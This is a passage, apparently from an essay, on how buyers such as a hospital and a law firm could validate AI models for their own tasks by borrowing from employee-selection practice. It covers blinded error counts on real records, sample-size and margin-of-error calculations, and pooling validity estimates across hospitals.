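|---|---|---|---|
| Most common task | General questions | Summarizing patient records | Drafting memos from case files |
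| Where the facts come from | Memory and the web | Records and treatment guidelines | Case files and a legal database |
| Length of answer | A few paragraphs | One page | Ten pages |
| Costly error | A false fact | A wrong dose or a missed allergy | A misquoted document or invented case |

Neither buyer could use the study as evidence about its main task, because both the work and the source of the facts differ from those in the study. If 15% of the hospital's requests were quick questions about drugs that the model answered from memory, the study might be relevant to those, but the other 85% would need separate evidence.

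Most buyers can't realistically run a local study that correlates test scores with errors, because they may be considering only three models. They can instead give all three the same real tasks and count the errors. Employers can rarely do this with applicants, though work samples come close. Sackett and colleagues found that selection methods tailored to a particular job, such as structured interviews and work samples, tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits.

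Suppose the hospital is comparing two models. One makes a serious error in 5% of its summaries and the other in 10%, including the same 3% of records where both make one. To detect the difference with 80% power, the hospital needs about 280 records summarized by both models. If each model summarized different records, it would need about 430 per model. At ten minutes per summary, checking the 560 summaries of the shared records would take about 93 hours. That is a substantial burden, but a small one compared with using the worse model for a year.

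The records should be a random sample, including the long and messy ones, and the models should run with the same search tools and instructions as the final product. The guidelines require safeguards to keep test scores from influencing ratings of job performance, so the people who check the summaries shouldn't know which model wrote them or how it scored on any benchmark. Two people should check some of the same summaries to show how reliable the error counts are.

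The law firm has fewer documents, and each contains many claims. Errors cluster within memos, which widens the margin of error. If 3% of claims are wrong and a checker reads 40 claims in each of 50 memos, the margin would be 0.7 percentage points if errors were independent, but it is 1.7 points if two claims from the same memo have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they are wrong. Checking ten claims in each of 200 memos takes the same number of checks and reduces the margin to 1.0 point. The firm would still have to read some memos in full to learn how many contain at least one error.

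Either buyer should repeat a smaller version of the study when the model, search tool or instructions change. The guidelines set no fixed expiry date for validity evidence and tell employers to consider how the job has changed since the study.

A group of hospitals could share the checking and cover enough models to estimate a validity coefficient, as long as they added new models and not just new hospitals. The guidelines encourage employers to run such cooperative studies. Each hospital could then combine the group's estimate with its own data, an approach that Sackett and colleagues also mention for hiring tests.

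For example, suppose the group finds an average validity of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between hospitals, and one member hospital's study of ten models finds 0.10. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives (0.50/0.0225 + 0.10/0.0625) / (1/0.0225 + 1/0.0625), or 0.39. The local result should lower the hospital's estimate only modestly, because a study of ten models is imprecise. If the local study had covered 50 independent models, the combined estimate would be 0.24.
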